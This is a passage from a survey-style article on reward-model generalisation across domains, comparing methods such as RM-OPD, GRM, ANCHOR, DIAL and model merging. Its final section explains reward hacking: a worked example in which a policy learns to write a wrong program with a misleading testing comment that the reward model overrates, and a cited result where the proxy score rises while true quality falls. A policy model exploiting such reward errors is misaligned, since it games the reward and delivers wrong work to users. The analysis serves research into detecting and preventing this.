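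Su and colleagues infer such conflicts from accuracy scores instead of measuring gradients. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) measured the gradients, but in a policy rather than a reward model. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on mathematics and general chat, the gradients from the two domains conflicted and differed in length at various points in training. Changing the proportions of the data didn't solve the problem. Even with 90% mathematics and 10% chat, the model did worse on mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

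More closely related domains may conflict less. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a policy trained only on mathematics with one trained on several domains. Each policy made 64 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. The multi-domain policy had a higher success rate on 16 problems, a lower rate on 11, and the same rate on three. The paper describes the study's three reasoning domains as helping one another.

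The formula is also accurate only for small steps. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) proposes a policy-training method that targets the interference the formula leaves out.

### Longer critiques count for more

Domains can also get unequal weight by accident. Su and colleagues drew equal numbers of prompts from each domain, but critiques of mathematics were much longer, so mathematics supplied 63.3% of the tokens the model wrote in training, compared with 22.0% for code and 14.8% for safety. If the loss is an average over tokens, mathematics has more than four times as much influence as safety.

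To correct this, Su and colleagues multiply each domain's training signal by its intended share divided by its actual share of tokens. If each domain's intended share is one third, the multipliers calculated from the overall proportions would be about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety, but the method recalculates them for each small batch.

Without this correction, average accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code, 2.5 points lower on safety, and almost unchanged on mathematics. The evidence is weaker for code than for safety. Most of the drop on code comes from seven of the 73 coding pairs in JudgeBench, and the correction made practically no difference on the 8,866 pairs in *Themis*. On safety, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks without the correction, including by 6.2 points on RewardBench 2.

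### From three specialists to one reward model

The correction is part of a larger method, also called RM-OPD, that first trains three separate specialists to judge mathematics, code and safety. Su and colleagues train these specialists using reinforcement learning on verdicts, then train a fourth model, the student, to imitate all three.

The student starts from the original language model and writes its own critiques of training pairs from every domain. The method sends each critique to the specialist for that domain, which calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

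log q − log p

where q is the specialist's probability for the token and p is the student's. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, the signal is about −2.30, and training makes it less likely.

This gives the student feedback on every token. Ordinary reinforcement learning on verdicts treats the whole critique as good or bad depending on its last line, so it also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right verdict, which happens often because there are only two possible verdicts.

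The specialists' prompts can also include written criteria for their domain. The mathematics criteria, for example, require the specialist to solve the problem before comparing the responses, and the safety criteria specify that refusing isn't automatically safer. The student never receives these criteria, unlike *Themis*'s reward model, which is given the relevant criterion with each prompt to limit interference. Giving the specialists the criteria raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points and made its critiques about a quarter longer.

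### How the student compares with mixed training

The next table compares RM-OPD with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mixture of domains. Each score is an average over four benchmarks, and the last row combines the scores of three separate models.

| | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| RM-OPD | 86.0% | 73.9% | 78.6% |
| Specialist for each domain | 86.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |

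The student did better than the mixed-training model in all three domains. It nearly matched the math and code specialists and beat the safety specialist. In one RM-Bench item, a user asks for the best way to destroy an opponent in chess. The mixed-training model treated "destroy" as a sign of harmful intent and preferred a refusal, while the student preferred the chess advice.

RM-OPD worked less well when Su and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On average across 16 tests, mixed training scored 71.5%, RM-OPD 75.4% and the specialists 77.4%, so RM-OPD closed about two thirds of the gap. On RewardBench 2's math prompts, mixed training scored 47.0%, RM-OPD 54.1% and the specialists 62.8%.

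In the DeepSeek experiment, the gap between the specialist and mixed training is about five points on math. Interference between domains explains at most part of it. The math-only model in the cumulative comparison scored 83.9%, three points below the math specialist, although both had trained only on math. Something other than interference, such as the length of training, must explain those three points.

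Another comparison does point to interference between the domains. When the training data contained only mathematics, RM-OPD and reinforcement learning on verdicts scored about the same on math, at 84.1% and 83.9%. When it contained all three domains, RM-OPD scored more than four points higher on math.

Su and colleagues also tested both models on chat and writing, which were not among the three training domains. On RM-Bench's chat items with style held equal, the original language model got 230 of 387 comparisons right, the mixed-training model got 225, and the RM-OPD model got 236. Training on the other domains therefore made almost no difference to accuracy on chat.

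On writing, which method did better depended on the test format. When the reward model had to prefer the best response over every alternative, RM-OPD scored 52.3% on creative writing, against 47.0% for mixed training, and 52.7% on professional content, against 46.0%. On simple pairs of creative writing responses, mixed training scored higher, at 67.7% to 65.0%.

### Different ways of reasoning for different tasks

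The domains may also conflict because they require different kinds of reasoning from a generative reward model. According to Zhang and colleagues, judging correctness requires following one line of reasoning in depth, whereas judging preference requires considering many criteria. Their reward model, Mix-GRM, learns to do both.

To make training examples, they first had a language model break existing critiques into units, each with a criterion, an assessment and a verdict. For preference tasks, they merged the units from several critiques of the same pair and removed duplicates. For correctness tasks, they had a model solve the problem, then reassess a few criteria using its solution. After supervised training on 9,000 examples, every version of the reward model went through reinforcement learning on 21,000 more, with rewards based only on the verdict.

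The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Kind of critique in supervised training | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% → 68.9% | 72.2% → 76.4% |
| Many criteria | 69.3% → 71.0% | 70.2% → 71.5% |
| Solve first | 65.9% → 71.0% | 72.8% → 77.7% |
| Matched to the task (Mix-GRM) | 70.0% → 72.6% | 73.5% → 78.7% |

The evidence is strong for correctness, where the many-criteria version gained little from reinforcement learning. On one chemistry question, that version chose the longer answer because it covered more of the options, and failed to detect the answer's wrong conclusion.

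The evidence for considering many criteria in preference tasks is weaker, because the two single-style versions tied overall. The many-criteria version led by 3.8 points on the preference items in RMB, one of the five benchmarks, but the solve-first version led by 5.5 points on those in RM-Bench. Considering many criteria did help in some cases. When a user asked a question in Japanese, the many-criteria version identified that one response was in English, while the solve-first version mainly evaluated historical facts and chose the English response.

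Mix-GRM did best on both kinds of task, so learning to judge one didn't have to make it worse at judging the other. It also learned to choose between the two styles. Its critiques had the intended structure for the task 73% of the time before reinforcement learning and 95% afterwards, even though the reward depended only on the verdict. Zhang and colleagues measured structure with simple indicators, such as the number of criteria and certain stock phrases. They also note that a sharp division between the styles may not suit tasks that require both, such as a research report that has to be accurate and well written.

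### Mixtures for scalar reward models

Interference might affect a scalar reward model more, because it can't write a different kind of critique for each task. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) trained a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters on preferences about roleplay, casual chat and creative text, separately and together, and found interference even between these three kinds of conversation.

| Training data | Roleplay | Casual chat | Text creation |
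|---|---|---|---|
| The same task only | 56.7% | 54.3% | 58.1% |
| All three tasks | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

Training on the tasks together lowered accuracy on each by about three to five points. But the single-task models were already close to guessing, so these results may not apply to more capable ones. To address the drop, Quan trained a separate group of experts for each kind of task and used a classifier to send each prompt to the right group. RM-OPD also uses specialists, but only during training, so developers end up with a single model.

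Malik and colleagues got more mixed results when they combined the Tulu and Skywork collections. All five of their language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged higher on RewardBench 2 when trained on both collections than on either one alone. But across the five models and six categories, the combination beat the better single collection in 12 cases, tied it in two and did worse in 16. It was always worse than Skywork alone on focus, and it never beat the better collection on math. For two models, its math score was lower than with either collection, though by as few as four prompts.

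The combination also had more data than either collection alone, which could have raised the average even if the domains didn't help each other. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) also compared mixtures, and got its best average from 5,000 counseling pairs and 5,000 general ones. Such an average shows that the mixture is a good compromise, but each domain may still have lost some performance.

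Domains can also interfere with each other when they share a cue, such as response length. *Patterning in Practice* tried to reduce a scalar reward model's preference for long responses by giving less weight to some of its training pairs. This greatly reduced the weight of pairs in which a full answer beats a refusal, since the full answer is usually longer. The correction made sense for chat, but it removed much of what the model had learned about when not to refuse. On harmless questions with alarming wording, accuracy fell by 44.1 points in the comparisons where style favored the right answer. Restoring the original weight of 2,112 such refusal pairs reduced the drop to 13.3 points.

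### Does interference persist in larger models?

Larger models seem to cope better with conflicting domains. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested scalar reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict so strongly that models trained on either one alone scored far below 50% on the other. In models trained on both, raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

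Their suggested explanation is that a reward model learns to recognize the kind of request and apply the standard for that kind, and that larger models do this more reliably. They found no conflict between these preferences and a set of preferences about summaries. Large models trained on both sets did as well on each as models trained on that set alone.

Malik and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they added the Skywork data to the Tulu data, the reward model built on Tulu 8B SFT lost 4.4 points on math and 1.0 on factuality, while the 70-billion-parameter version improved in all six categories. They didn't train the larger model on Skywork alone, so that might have worked better than the combination.

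Some conflicts between domains remain even in large models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter scalar models on combinations of the dataset's four subsets. Combining General, STEM and Code gave better RM-Bench scores on chat, math and code than any of the three subsets alone, but the safety score was three to four points lower than with General or STEM alone. Adding the Multilingual subset made the model worse on almost every measure.

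| Training data | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and Code | 75.4% | 84.5% | 69.3% | 90.4% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual | 86.2% | 82.4% | 66.8% | 94.1% | 69.4% |
| All four subsets | 73.6% | 82.7% | 66.1% | 91.4% | 68.9% |

The model trained on all the subsets scored 12.6 points lower on chat than the one trained on the Multilingual subset alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to different style preferences in Multilingual and the other subsets. If so, the conflict is more between two groups of annotators than between two domains. A larger model could resolve it only by inferring from the prompt which group's preferences applied, and the prompt may not contain that information.

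The generative reward model did better with the same mixture. Adding the Multilingual subset lowered the scalar model's overall RM-Bench score by 1.4 points and its JudgeBench score by 4.8. The generative model, which had 49 billion parameters and a different starting point, lost 0.1 points on RM-Bench and gained 1.7 on JudgeBench.

Su and colleagues tested only models with about 7 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the conflict they found between mathematics and safety would also shrink in larger models. Repeating their cumulative experiment at 70 billion parameters, with the same training time for every domain, would help show whether the smaller models lacked capacity or the domains' standards really conflict.

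## Can judgment be carried into a domain that has no preference labels?

Training on a mixture of domains requires preference pairs from each of them, and for many domains nobody has collected any. Researchers have tried four ways to manage without them: preserving more of what the language model learned before preference training, using unlabeled text from the target domain, reusing weights from a model with the right expertise, and describing the target domain's standard for a good response in words. A correct judgment requires the right standard, the knowledge to apply it and resistance to surface cues, and each method supplies only some of these.

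### Keeping the language model's output layer

The scoring layer of a new reward model starts with random weights, and fitting the network to it can distort features that the language model learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to limit the damage with a method called GRM. It keeps the original output layer beside the scoring layer, so both read the same hidden states, and trains them together:

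total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

text loss = −log σ(β log π(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the output layer gives to the chosen response y, β is a constant, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The text loss falls as that probability rises, so the hidden states must stay useful for writing text as well as scoring it.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of general preferences. They tested it on held-out pairs from the same collection, on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on MT-Bench, which contains human verdicts on chat responses.

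| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 40,000 | Scoring layer only | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |

GRM helped most on HHH-Alignment, where it added 6 to 8 points, compared with 1 to 3 on the training collection. The model in the last row, in which only the scoring layer was trained and the rest of the network stayed frozen, did worst everywhere, so the pretrained features need some adjustment before they can support good judgments.

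On RewardBench, the gains were largest in Reasoning, which covers code and mathematics. With 40,000 training pairs and Mistral 7B as the starting model, a version of GRM raised accuracy from 57.9% to 82.5% on Reasoning, from 74.7% to 81.5% on safety and from 89.7% to 96.7% on chat. But other small changes to the loss moved the Reasoning score almost as much. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, raised it to 79.7%, and requiring a minimum gap between the two responses' scores lowered it to 43.6%. Because all these models were trained on the same pairs, such large swings are more likely to come from a cue than from mathematical skill. The format of the final answer is a strong cue in RewardBench's math pairs.

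GRM is meant to protect existing knowledge and keep the model from fitting accidental features of its training data. It gives the model no information about what makes a response good in the target domain.

### Anchoring the hidden states

The penalty Le and colleagues put on changes to the hidden states is part of a method called ANCHOR. They trained large models on a smaller model's labels to imitate a situation where people can't judge the responses themselves.

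They first split a preference dataset in half. A small model, with 1 billion parameters for Llama or 1.7 billion for Qwen, learned from the original labels in one half. For each pair in the other half, it then estimated the probability q that the first response was better. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on those estimates with the loss

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] + λD

where p is the student's own probability that the first response is better. D is the average squared difference between the student's final-layer hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original model, added up over the two responses. The constant λ was 0.0001.

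The study used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each student was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two about the same quality, so no test measured transfer from chat to code, or even from helpfulness to harmlessness. The datasets still differ considerably. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and different kinds of annotators labeled the datasets.

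Le and colleagues measure the result in three ways:

- raw gain: the student's accuracy minus the weak teacher's, on the source dataset
- gain abroad: the same difference on a target dataset
- net transfer: the gain abroad minus any accuracy the student lost to the teacher on the source

Results from a competing method, SEAM, show why the third measure, net transfer, is useful. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on general principles, and the weak model uses them to choose a label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.67 points behind on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer of −5.72. The ANCHOR student gained 3.57 points on HelpSteer3 and 8.19 on Anthropic Helpful. With no loss on HelpSteer3 to subtract, its net transfer was also 8.19.

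ANCHOR won or tied 41 of its 60 comparisons with other methods, but those comparisons overlap. Gain abroad equals net transfer when a student loses nothing on the source, and no ANCHOR student lost anything there.

Comparing the students with models trained on the target is more informative. On average, ANCHOR students scored 5.45 points below a strong model trained on the target's original labels, and students trained on the weak labels without anchoring scored 6.37 points below it. A strong model trained on the source's original labels scored 5.22 points below it. ANCHOR therefore recovered most of the points lost to the weak labels, but left the gap between datasets about as wide as ordinary training does. Applying ANCHOR to a model trained on the source's original labels would show whether it can narrow that gap too.

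The anchored student that fell behind its teacher on a second helpfulness dataset, Anthropic Helpful, was a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3. The table shows accuracy on Anthropic Helpful for models of both families.

| Model and training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher, HelpSteer3 | 53.0% | 59.4% |
| Student, weak labels only | 54.4% | 59.4% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| Student, SEAM | 62.9% | 67.6% |
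| Strong model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| Strong model, original Anthropic Helpful labels | 72.6% | 71.3% |

Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to didn't help the Qwen student. Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because the strong Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored below the teacher. The two datasets seem to reward different things, and preserving more knowledge can't fix that.

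Weak anchoring also works well. Le and colleagues tried three values of λ in three combinations of model and source, and the smallest was best or tied for best in all nine tests, on both sources and targets. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the hidden states worked better on one target in the Llama experiment (a gain of 9.03 points against 7.93) and worse on the other (4.16 against 8.19). Staying close to the pretrained model has fairly good support and agrees with the comparison of training methods in GENIES, but the evidence doesn't show which way of doing it is best.

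### Making the source and target look alike

A reward model may fail on a new domain because its hidden states encode the domain so strongly that the boundary it learned between good and bad responses no longer separates them correctly. Wu and Choudhury propose DIAL, a method meant to remove this difference between domains from the hidden states, using labeled pairs from the original domain and unlabeled text from the new one.

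DIAL adds a second small network, the critic, beside the scoring layer. Training alternates between two steps. The first trains the critic to give high values to source texts and low values to target texts. The gap between the two average values estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the hidden states of one group would have to move to match those of the other. The second step trains the language model to shrink that gap and the scoring layer to fit the source preferences. A penalty limits how steeply the critic's output can change, because otherwise the critic could widen the gap just by scaling up its values.

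If the method succeeds, the critic can't tell the domains apart, and the scoring layer has to separate good from bad using features that both share. Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) × W

where W is the distance between the domains, K limits how steeply the reward can change, and error is the average probability that the model gives to the worse response. With a source error of 0.30, a K of 1 and a distance of 0.2, the target error would be at most 0.40. The theorem uses a single true reward function for both domains, however, so it assumes that they share a standard.

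Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with Gemma 2B in four settings. The table shows averages within each setting, and the last column is for a model trained on the target's own labels.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers on Reddit → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites of Reddit answers → the originals | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
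| 10 labeled safety pairs → the rest of the dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of student essays → whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well across languages as training on labels in the target language. The target texts were machine translations from the same Reddit collections, so the language changed while the standard for judging the texts stayed the same. The rewrites also kept the original verdicts, and the ten safety pairs came from the same dataset as the test.

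The essays are the only setting in which the task itself changed. Annotators scored fragments of 10 to 100 words, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, in one dataset and complete essays in the other. DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap between training on the source and training on the target. Adding GRM's text loss to source training gave a slightly higher rank correlation than DIAL (0.562), but DIAL scored higher on a second correlation measure (0.577 against 0.567).

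GRM's loss was less useful in the other settings. It averaged about 61% across languages, a point below plain source training, and about 75% with the ten safety pairs, about ten points below. Preserving the model's ability to write text evidently helps with some shifts but not others.

DIAL mainly addresses surface cues, as a toy experiment shows. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, and in the source data the four matching items always came from one category, such as fruit. A model trained only on the source data learned to choose whatever wasn't fruit, and did about as well as guessing when the matching items were vegetables. DIAL learned the intended rule from unlabeled examples of the target data.

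The network could also have matched the domains the wrong way round. Wu and Choudhury describe a case in which the source task is to pick the vegetable among fruits and the target task is to pick the fruit among vegetables. If the model represents fruit and vegetables alike, the two sets become indistinguishable, yet the score can still depend on "not fruit". Similarly, the network might align helpful chat answers with compliant answers to dangerous requests, and the critic could not detect the mistake because it has no information about which responses are good.

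*GRAM* (2025) pretrains a reward model on unlabeled pairs of responses before training it on preferences. Pretraining on 100,000 pairs of summaries led to better judgments of summaries than pretraining on general pairs, but both versions then needed 5,000 labeled pairs of summaries.

### Borrowing knowledge from another model

Mathematics and code have few preference pairs but many worked solutions, and developers have released language models fine-tuned on them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, add such a model's knowledge to a general reward model by averaging their weights. The two must start from the same pretrained model, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. For the main layers of the network, the merge is

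merged weight = λ × (weight in the math or code model) + (1 − λ) × (weight in the reward model)

The main experiments used a λ of 0.35, so a weight of 0.30 in the math model and 0.10 in the reward model would become 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.17. The same average applies to the numbers that represent each token, except that tokens found in only one model keep their own values. The scoring layer comes unchanged from the reward model, since the other model has none, and the merge itself involves no training.

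Lin and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They then merged it separately with two math models, MetaMath and MAmmoTH, and with a code model. These are the RewardBench results.

| RewardBench category | Reward model alone | With MetaMath | With MAmmoTH | With code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 47.6% | 44.5% | 44.7% | 45.6% |
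| Safety | 44.6% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 43.9% |
| Code | 78.9% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| Math | 68.2% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 71.8% |

Merging the reward model with a math model raised accuracy on math by up to 17 points, but accuracy on Chat Hard and safety, already below chance, fell slightly. Merging adds knowledge but doesn't change the standard by which responses are scored, so one wouldn't expect a math model to improve the reward model's judgments about when to refuse.

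Lin and colleagues conclude that each merge helps most in its own domain. Their results clearly support this for mathematics, but merging with MetaMath raised the code score slightly more than merging with the code model did. Either knowledge of mathematics helps with judging code, as some of the step-checking experiments suggested, or merging with any model trained on exact reasoning has a similar effect.

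Format may also explain part of the math gains. After a merge, a reward model built on Mistral improved from 55.0% to 85.0% on RewardBench's math pairs, but it gained far less on tests without the same formatting cue. When it chose among 16 answers to each school mathematics problem, the share of correct choices rose from 44.2% to 46.6%. On Auto-J, another set of math preferences, accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.6%. Those scores are consistent with a set of 32 pairs, in which case the gain is a single pair. The Llama model improved more at selecting answers, from 35.3% to 40.7% with MetaMath. Merging with the code model left the result for selecting programs unchanged at 17.2%.

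Developers still need a small set of labeled pairs to choose λ, but this is a better use of the pairs than training on them. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on the Auto-J math pairs instead, its RewardBench math score rose by only half a point. They recommend a λ between 0.2 and 0.5, since accuracy falls when too much of the reward model is lost. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) also uses merging to give models that interpret images the preferences of a text-only reward model.

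### Putting the standard into words

In the three methods so far, the reward model infers what makes a response good from the source preferences. A model that follows written principles receives that standard with the prompt, which directly addresses the first requirement for a correct judgment.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model of this kind from Qwen3-8B. It reads a principle, a prompt and several responses, reasons about them, then scores and ranks the responses. One principle favors clear, concise language without jargon, and another calls for relevant examples. Four large language models supplied the training judgments. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for agreeing with those judgments, with larger penalties for misordering responses of very different quality.

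The researchers wrote 200 principles, trained on 150 and kept the other 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. Its verdicts also came from language models, and people then checked them. The table shows pairwise accuracy on RABench by the domain of the prompt.

| | Chat | Code | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 71.7% | 69.2% | 66.6% | 77.7% |
| RewardAnything | 81.6% | 81.9% | 79.6% | 84.4% |
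| Same method, without principles | 71.4% | 57.5% | 68.2% | 75.6% |

RewardAnything applied unfamiliar principles about equally well in all four domains. But the math score measures how well it ranks answers to math prompts by a principle such as clarity or tone, which doesn't require finding errors. The model without principles was bound to do badly, since the principle determines which response is right. Yu and colleagues also trained on all four domains, so the experiment tests transfer to new principles, not to new domains.

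RM-Bench comes closer to testing judgments of correctness. When instructed to put factual accuracy above style and length, RewardAnything scored 76.7% on chat, 90.3% on math, 75.2% on code and 90.2% on safety. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, 77.1%, 57.0% and 84.4% with the same instruction. So the instruction alone wasn't enough, and the model needed training to apply it.

The team behind HelpSteer3-Preference ran an experiment that separates the two effects. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started from the comments that annotators had written about each response. A language model turned the comments into short principles, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability", each with a yes or no for whether the response satisfied it. The researchers kept only principles on which the annotators agreed, which left about 33,000 examples and 1,414 distinct principles. They then trained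 Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer yes or no, with the reward

r = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the reward is about 1.39. The model generates one word to produce this reward, so it uses about as much compute as an ordinary scalar reward model. The next table compares the RM-Bench results of versions of this model with those of a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses.

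| Training and test | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no principles | 73.6% | 82.7% | 66.1% | 91.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained on "helpfulness" alone | 74.2% | 82.4% | 70.4% | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Many principles in training, "accuracy of information" in every test | 84.6% | 80.7% | 69.9% | 92.2% | 79.6% |
| Many principles in training, a suitable one for each test category | 85.3% | 81.9% | 70.4% | 96.9% | 80.5% |

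Most of the improvement in chat came from training on many principles. Choosing a suitable principle for each test category added only 0.5 to 1.2 points in chat, math and code, where judging responses by accuracy is close to the right standard anyway. It added 4.7 points in safety, the one domain missing from the training data, because the annotators had skipped unsafe requests. This result is the best evidence among the four methods that a developer can supply a missing standard without preference labels from the target domain, although the starting model had probably already learned much about refusals.

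The principles did not help on math, where the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher. The obstacle there is probably knowledge, and a model that can work through the problem has an advantage. A generative version that Wang and colleagues trained from Qwen3-32B scored 92.0% on math and 77.0% on code. It was worse than the scalar version at judging qualities such as clarity and relevance, scoring 83.8% against 91.6% on 487 pairs that people had labeled by principle. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus on correctness even when the principle concerns something else.

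They also found that RewardAnything was right on JudgeBench 77.1% of the time when the better response came first but 65.1% when it came second. Their own models avoid this position bias by scoring each response separately.

Someone still has to know which principles to judge by. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found in a preliminary test that principles language models wrote for themselves barely improved their judgments, while a filtered set improved them markedly. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar problem with Rubric-RM-8B, a reward model that judges by criteria it generates. The model scored 92.3% on RewardBench's chat pairs and 83.6% on reasoning, but 57.7% on safety, not far above guessing. *AdaPRA* (2026), which judges the work of data-science agents, takes its criteria as input and can revise them as it goes.

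## Does a reward that transfers also train a better model?

Developers can use a reward model's scores to pick the best of N finished responses or to train the policy. Accuracy on fixed preference pairs predicts best-of-N results better than training results, because training pushes the policy toward high scores and can lead it to responses that the reward model overrates and that a fixed test rarely includes.

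### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose a policy answers a programming question correctly half the time. The reward model gives every correct answer a score of 2 and nearly every wrong answer a score of 0. But one answer in 1,000 is a wrong program that scores 10 because the reward model wrongly counts a comment in it as proof of testing. If we pair a random correct answer with a random wrong one, the reward model scores the correct answer higher 99.8% of the time.

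If policy training runs until it can't improve further, the probability of each answer becomes

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The table shows what the user gets in each case.

| Method | Correct answer | Wrong answer with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no reward model | 50% | 0.1% |
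| Best of 16 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Best of 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Policy training, β = 2 | 67.7% | 7.4% |
| Policy training, β = 1 | 14.1% | 84.0% |

The misleading comment rarely turns up among 16 answers but usually does among 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on selection methods, calls it a common trend for performance to rise and then fall as the number of answers increases.

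Policy training also depends on the size of the error. If the misleading answer scored 3 instead of 10, best-of-16 selection would choose it just as often, but its share after training with β = 1 would be only 0.5%. Pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases.

Real training may stop long before this limit, and the policy has to write the misleading comment at least once before the reward can reinforce it. But an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear about 60 times in a run that samples 60,000. Such errors are probably more common in domains that the preference data didn't cover.

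*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the same pattern in a policy trained on medical questions, with written criteria as the reward instead of a scalar reward model. On a different set of medical questions, the proxy score and the measure of true quality both rose at first. True quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, true quality fell 22 points from its peak.

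### Training on chat and improving at mathematics

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model without chat training, and used 5,000 prompts: competition mathematics problems, web questions in many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. For mathematics and web questions, the reward was either an automatic check of the final answer or a score from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was not given the correct answer. Chat requests have no correct answer to check, so their reward always came from the reward model.

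MATH500 and AIME test competition mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test Python programming. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another language model judges the policy's answers to open-ended requests against answers from versions of GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 44.1% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
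| Math, checker | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 61.1% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Math, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 57.6% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web, checker | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 62.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 56.1% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 56.4% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training with a reward model nearly matched math training with a checker on MATH500 and HumanEval, though it did slightly worse on AIME and MBPP. It did far better on open-ended requests. That lead persisted when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge and when the Arena-Hard comparison corrected for length and formatting.

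This is transfer by the policy. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, so the reward model rarely scored mathematical answers, and the result doesn't show that it judges them well. The reward model's preference data also included mathematics and code, so it wasn't trained only on chat.

Much of the improvement probably came from the policy learning to use abilities it already had. Before training, a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, and afterwards at most 3.2% did. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started with a lower HumanEval score than the 4B model (32.9%) but reached 90.2% after chat training, so the starting scores partly measure a failure to produce a usable answer. When Yin and colleagues allowed 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the original 4B model solved 33.3% at least once, and the chat-trained model solved 36.7%.

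They attribute the MATH500 gains to better reasoning, since few of the original model's errors were correct solutions in the wrong format. But they counted broken outputs, such as endlessly repeated text, as reasoning errors, so learning to finish an answer cleanly would also count as better reasoning.

The run that used the reward model on mathematics prompts is a more direct test of how well it scores mathematical answers. On MATH500, the resulting policy came within a point of the one trained with a checker, which suggests that the reward model's scores were good enough to train on. A run that rewarded only finishing in the requested format would show how much of the gain depended on assessing correctness at all.

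Yin and colleagues also conclude that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen3-4B-Base, because math training with a checker produced an Arena-Hard gain about 70% as large as chat training did. The evidence is better for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to answer requests. Training with a checker left its Arena-Hard score between 25.0% and 27.2%, close to the original 26.0%, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 45.9%. Chat training raised this model's HumanEval score by only 1.8 points, or three problems, which also suggests that Qwen's large code gains came from learning to respond properly.

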